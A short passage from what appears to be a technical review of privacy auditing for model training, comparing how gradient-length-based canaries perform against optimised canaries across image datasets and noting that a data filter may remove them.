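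An auditor who can set gradients doesn't need to design data, since any gradient of length C along a quiet weight works. An auditor limited to real inputs needs a canary that keeps a strong, distinctive gradient for thousands of steps and leaves a trace in the final model. BadGD's calculation at one fixed set of weights addresses neither requirement.

Boglioni and colleagues ran the closest practical test of the idea by adjusting images to make their gradients as long as possible in a substitute model. These images were better canaries than random or mislabelled ones. Compared with canaries optimised through the whole training run, they did better on CIFAR-10, about equally well on CIFAR-100, and worse on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. Gradient length is therefore a useful guide to choosing canaries, but it does not reliably identify the best one. Modi and colleagues' filter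 also detects this kind of signal, so a canary chosen for its long gradient may be among the first examples it removes.
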